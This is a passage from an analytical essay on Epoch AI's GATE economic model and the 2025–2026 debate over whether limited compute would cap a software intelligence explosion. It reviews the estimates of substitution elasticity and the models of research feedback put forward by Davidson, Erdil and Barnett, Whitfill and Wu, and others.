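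Epoch offers several reasons why real investors spend so much less than GATE recommends, including fear of future regulation or taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and conformism. It accepts that investors may see a flaw in GATE that its designers missed, but still concludes that the results are some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That evidence is weak, because a model that leaves out an important cost would recommend too much investment, and GATE leaves out robots, training data and competition between companies.

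### The reviews by Greenblatt and Golub

Epoch thanked two outside reviewers for detailed comments. One was Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who knew Davidson's model well and wrote *Comments from Ryan*. He thought GATE was better at showing how income from automation pays for new chip factories. His main objection was that its assumptions were "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance", whether in speed or quality. He also found no allowance for the compute used in research experiments, which he believed was more than that used for either training or useful inference. The website's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median, and he doubted that any settings could reproduce his view. He had spent about three hours on the review and skimmed some sections.

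The equations support his main objection. Digital workers count as human workers in each task, and once AI can perform every task, further training adds nothing to its abilities, so more compute only increases the number of digital workers. His point about experiments is also sound, because the planner can use compute only for training and for running digital workers.

The economist Ben Golub's review for Epoch AI is much more favorable. He expected the treatment of technological progress to become a benchmark and recommended publication. He particularly liked the separate treatment of hardware and software improvements. His main concern was the fixed substitution parameter. AI that begins by doing routine work for experts might later supervise or replace them, so the way people and AI complement each other could change completely during the simulation. He also asked for taxes and subsidies,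 a clearer account of how training reduces inference costs, and attention to the harms of AI. If companies ignore risks such as biological weapons or loss of control, they may be investing too much in AI research rather than too little.

Epoch accepted much of this. The published paper lists the fixed parameter among its limitations and cites the same research on it that Golub does. Potlogea and Ho mention that the case for more investment must be weighed against AI's harms. They also acknowledge the complaint that GATE rules out a software intelligence explosion, but they do not change the model to allow one. They point out that some critics call GATE too aggressive and others call it too conservative, and treat this as a reason to take its results seriously. This is a poor reason, because the two groups object to different parts of the model and both could be right. Leaving out robots would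 make GATE's forecasts too fast before full automation, while leaving out AI researchers would make them too slow.

### Actual spending and chip sales

Davidson expected worldwide spending on computation to double about every three years after wake-up. He based this on the growth of semiconductor sales, the time needed to build a factory and the expansion of munitions production in wartime. He also expected FLOP per dollar to double every three years, at least at first. If both held, the amount of computation bought per year would double about every 18 months.

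The actual pace has been twice as fast. According to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Doubling every nine months gives a 16-fold increase over three years, compared with fourfold under Davidson's assumption. Most of the difference seems to come from spending. If FLOP per dollar improves by about 27.5% a year, the starting rate in GATE, then spending on AI chips has nearly doubled every year.

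The comparison is not exact, because AI chips are a young product that started from a small base, while Davidson drew on the whole semiconductor industry. It is also unclear whether wake-up has happened, because nobody directly measures the share of tasks that AI could readily automate. If it has not, Davidson's error is larger, because he expected investment to grow more slowly before wake-up. In his toy model, if chip growth continued at the observed rate, the later speed of progress would rise from about 0.4 to 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, and takeoff would take about five years instead of eight.

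GATE errs in the opposite direction. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*. The plans for 2026 that Fortune (October 2026) listed in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* total as much as $740 billion. The planner's $20 trillion is about 49 times the 2025 figure and 27 times the 2026 one. The companies' totals include some spending unrelated to AI and leave out all other investors, but neither correction could close the gap.

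Davidson's growth rates were predictions of what people would do, so sales figures can show that they were too low. GATE's $20 trillion is what a planner should spend if full automation is certain and everyone shares the gains. Comparing it with actual spending can show that it is a bad forecast, but not whether investors are too cautious or the model is wrong. Wachter and Wachter instead use investment data to infer how much growth investors expect from AI, though those expectations may also be wrong.

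Chip prices are a better test of one part of GATE, the extra cost of expanding quickly. If the stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year while 30% of it wears out, the formula for hurried purchases gives a cost of about 14 times the normal price. But GATE's normal price comes from the roughly $40,000 buyers paid for Nvidia's H100 chip in 2023, when sales were growing even faster. That price already reflected the shortage, so the default settings probably make rapid expansion too expensive.

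Neither comparison tests how much AI speeds up research, because people can buy more chips without any help from AI. In its annual report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) called GATE the most complete macroeconomic model of AI it knew of, but listed calibration against real-world data as future work. By then, Davidson had joined Epoch's board.

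## 2025 and 2026: would limited compute stop software-driven acceleration?

GATE rules out a software intelligence explosion by design. In early 2025 Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then both at Epoch AI, argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that such an explosion is also unlikely in reality, because AI research needs experiments, which require chips. The article is mainly about whether AI will transform the economy through research or ordinary work.

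### Research and ordinary work

Several heads of AI companies expect automating research to matter most. Erdil and Barnett disagree, citing past growth. Labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Private and public research each contributed about 0.2 percentage points, together roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so automating ordinary work should be worth far more than automating research.

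These figures bear on where AI's economic value will come from, but not on how fast AI can improve itself. Software research could be a tiny part of the economy and still make AI much more capable within a year.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will master research jobs early. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of the 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists, including only one of the five most important. The others require physical work, coordination with colleagues or very long projects. They reason that by the time AI can do all of that, it will already have automated much of the ordinary workforce.

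Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI researchers, who do almost all their work on computers. So far, AI also seems to have changed work inside AI companies more than elsewhere. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also cites a survey of more than 5,000 business executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. Lines of code are a crude measure of research, though, and Erdil and Barnett's prediction concerns whole jobs.

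### A ceiling on speed

The article treats AI research as a special case because AI that improves its own software could in principle set off an explosion. Erdil and Barnett thought an explosion about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. They considered it more plausible that research needs both ideas and experimental data, and that neither can fully replace the other. Among fields of software, AI has had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest progress, each by a factor of three to four a year.

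They acknowledged that this coincidence does not show how strong the bottleneck is, and that no good estimate existed. As a stand-in, they used a 2014 study of US manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval, which estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, σ, at 0.7. The substitution parameter ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, so this estimate corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4.

The ceiling follows from the CES formula. Let L be the cognitive labour that goes into research and K the compute available for experiments, with equal weights and both set to 1 today:

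pace of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative and K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, so the pace approaches (½)^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = −0.4, an unlimited number of perfect researchers could speed up progress less than sixfold.

The ceiling also depends on the assumption of equal weights. If AI companies divide their budgets efficiently, each weight equals that input's share of research spending, and compute may well take more than half. The last column of the table shows the ceiling if compute takes two-thirds.

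| ρ | σ | Maximum speed-up, equal weights | Maximum speed-up, compute weight ⅔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2.3 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | no limit | no limit |

Erdil and Barnett went further and wrote that an elasticity of 0.7 would end an explosion before software had become ten times as efficient. They did not show the calculation, but it can be reconstructed. Suppose AI does all the research, so that L grows in step with software efficiency while K stays fixed. Progress speeds up only while a 1% gain in efficiency raises research input by more than 1/r percent. With equal weights on L and K, a 1% increase in labour raises research input by 0.5% at first, and by less and less as labour becomes abundant. So acceleration cannot begin unless r is above 2, and it ends once efficiency has grown by a factor of (r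 − 1)^(−1/ρ). With r = 3 and ρ = −0.4, that factor is 5.7. With the same ρ, the claim holds for any r below about 3.5, which covers nearly all the published central estimates.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson answered in April 2025 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* He called the compute bottleneck the best objection to an explosion, but argued that figures from manufacturing overstate it.

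In studies of ρ, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two. An explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude, far outside the range in which anyone has tested the CES formula. This is a good reason to distrust the ceiling of 5.7, which could be too low or too high.

Davidson also notes that economists measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AIs doing research would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. That is already slightly above the maximum speed-up from unlimited labour at ρ = −0.4. If the guess is even roughly right, the manufacturing figure is wrong for AI, though eight guesses are weak evidence.

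Longer-run studies find values of ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI could make such changes in days or weeks. But factories adapt partly by buying different machines over the years, and an AI company would have to keep the chips it has during a software intelligence explosion.

His most important argument is that research depends on experiments rather than on compute itself, and better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency doubles both the number of researchers and the number of experiments, research doubles too. The value of ρ then no longer matters, and the old condition that r must exceed one applies again.

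A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. A company with a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of those, however good its algorithms are. Davidson replies that researchers might learn to extrapolate from smaller experiments. He adds that training runs grew faster than the supply of chips over ten years, so the world could run significantly fewer of these large experiments, yet progress did not slow.

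This history is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and may have made up for the loss. In a later exchange with readers, Davidson guessed that the number of such experiments had shrunk only a little, and said it might not have shrunk at all. Henry Josephson, in a guest post for Epoch in May 2025, also saw whether findings from small models transfer to large ones as a crux of the debate. Gundlach and colleagues found that some major innovations save much more compute at large scale, which supports the sceptics because a small experiment would understate the value of these innovations.

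A reader raised a different historical objection. Since 2012, compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude, while human labour on frontier research had grown by only three or four. If the two were as hard to substitute for each other as the manufacturing figure implies, one of them should have become an almost total bottleneck during that time. Davidson found this compelling against the version of the argument that uses raw compute, but less so against the one that counts near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less.

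Finally, Davidson thinks a low ceiling on the speed of progress is implausible in itself. With unlimited superintelligent researchers, he thinks progress would surely become more than ten times as fast, and probably more than 30 times, because they could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every part of the system. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He bases that range on his intuition about the maximum speed, informed by conversations with AI researchers, not on a measurement of ρ.

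Within this range, Davidson expects compute to matter little until cognitive labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. The formula gives a less comfortable picture:

| Increase in cognitive labour | Speed-up at ρ = −0.4 | Speed-up at ρ = −0.2 | Speed-up at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000-fold | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |

After a thousandfold increase, the two ends of his own range already differ by a factor of three.

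Davidson puts the chance of an explosion at 10% to 40%. He defines an explosion as effective training compute growing by at least five orders of magnitude within a year, without new hardware. If software currently improves threefold a year, an explosion would require it to progress about ten times as fast as it does now, which a ρ of −0.4 would rule out but a ρ of −0.2 would not. If software improves tenfold a year, as Ho estimated in 2026, an explosion would require only five times the current pace, just under the maximum that a ρ of −0.4 allows.

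Davidson wrote that it was hard to know whether he disagreed with Epoch's conclusion. They may not have disagreed about the probability of an explosion, since Erdil and Barnett called one unlikely but did not rule it out, and Davidson's whole probability range is below 50%. Davidson and Epoch did disagree about how much one can learn about AI research from an estimate based on factories.

### Evidence from AI companies

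Two economists, Whitfill and Wu (2025), soon tried to replace the factory data with figures from AI companies. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. When compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily substitute compute for researchers will shift strongly towards compute. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the size of this shift.

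Using raw compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that researchers can readily substitute for compute and that a fixed supply of compute would not cap progress. They then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, dividing research compute by the compute used for training. This gave an estimate of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although σ cannot be negative. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. The two results differ because a unit of compute became much cheaper over the decade, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive as training runs grew.

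Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first version. But if that version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the result, and the result changed completely. This favours the second version, but its data have a serious flaw. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant throughout their data, and the regression cannot show how companies respond when that number changes.

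A later Epoch estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, suggests that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. The two sources may define research differently. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the estimate of σ would not be affected. It would be affected if the error changed over time, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to their research teams, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

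Also in 2025, Anson Ho of Epoch worked with Whitfill on what a moderate bottleneck would do to r. They argued that the available statistics were too weak to settle the matter and called for experiments, such as giving researchers different compute budgets at random. In the meantime they considered the case of ρ = 0, in which there is no ceiling but fixed compute still slows progress. The condition for an explosion then becomes:

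(1 − compute's share of research spending) × r > 1

They estimated compute's share at about two-thirds from OpenAI's spending, so r would have to exceed 3 for software progress to accelerate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their central estimates of r as 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. Dividing these by three gives 0.63 and 0.42, both below the equivalent threshold of 1.

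This result casts doubt on Davidson's claim that returns were "comfortably" high enough for an explosion if ρ is zero. A month earlier, he and Eth had lowered their range for r to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware, which puts the threshold inside the range. But Ho and Whitfill's correction assumes that better software does not reduce the compute each experiment needs. If it reduces that compute by the same factor as it multiplies researchers, the correction disappears.

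In August 2025 Davidson and Thomas Houlden modelled how large an explosion might be, using a central r of 1.2. They estimated a probability of about 60% that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year. Davidson's estimate of 10% to 40% was lower, but it was for five orders of magnitude of progress. Three years of progress at recent growth rates for training compute and software comes to between three and four orders of magnitude.

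### The models of 2026

Tadepalli separates efficiency from capability, which r combines. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. Both must improve fast enough, because the remaining human tasks limit overall progress if capability doesn't grow, and a fixed number of AI researchers is spread ever more thinly if efficiency doesn't.

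The estimate for capability starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The central estimate for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of one. For efficiency it is 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both exceed the threshold in 49% of simulated draws, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability.

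The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it estimates what would happen without that bottleneck. Even then, the odds of an explosion are close to even. If Ho and Whitfill's correction applied in full, the top of the efficiency interval would fall from 2.52 to 0.84, and an explosion would be very unlikely. The amount of compute that experiments need therefore matters as much as the rate of efficiency progress, which Tadepalli identifies as the largest source of uncertainty within the model.

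Cunningham and colleagues avoid ρ by asking how much each improvement in AI adds to research effort. They measure improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They assume that r is one, so progress accelerates only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, or raise it by about 15% a point. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI. AI had improved by about 16 points since early 2025, when the gain was probably close to zero. The reported gain therefore works out at 9% a point, so the feedback was too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it seemed to be growing stronger.

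This conclusion depends on uncertain estimates. The assumption that r is one comes from setting both software progress and research inputs at threefold a year. With Ho's tenfold estimate for software, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the reported gain. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain would be about 4% a point, below the threshold for either value of r.

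They also describe how fixed compute could stop progress even if experiments required no compute. Better algorithms might help only in larger training runs. In their extreme example, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't raise capability until training compute increases.

Davidson's work has also moved beyond software. Forethought gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself: 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out how such loops combine. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. In simple cases, the strengths of the loops add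 up. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade out alone, but an extra 0.4 from reinvested income would bring the total to 1.1, above the threshold of 1.

In their simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. The result does not support the case for a software intelligence explosion, because the simulation does not hold the stock of chips fixed. It is closer to Epoch's 2024 view, when it expected acceleration if chips and AI researchers increased together.

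### No single Epoch view

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that a software intelligence explosion will happen, and in 2025 they estimated that AI able to replace human workers in general would arrive in 2045 or later. They still expect explosive economic growth. In Erdil and Barnett's account, AI takes over ordinary work, the larger economy reinvests in chips and other capital, and growth may become ten or more times as fast as today. On this view, people would notice the change long before its peak, because several waves of automation would already have disrupted the labour market.

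The compute bottleneck does not by itself imply the late dates. Barnett makes the same argument but has shorter timelines, because the supply of chips can also grow quickly when investors pay for them. The rapid growth in METR's time horizons makes 2045 harder to defend, though METR's tasks come from software and research, so they are weaker evidence about other work.

By May 2025 Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett had left Epoch and were publishing at Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate ordinary jobs. Epoch had no settled position after they left. Both the Erdil and Barnett article and the call for experiments appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, whose posts reflect their authors' views and not necessarily Epoch's. Ho remained uncertain about an explosion. Phil Trammell, who works at both Stanford and Epoch, co-wrote the 2026 paper that found the feedback too weak so far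 but did not rule out an acceleration in the near future.
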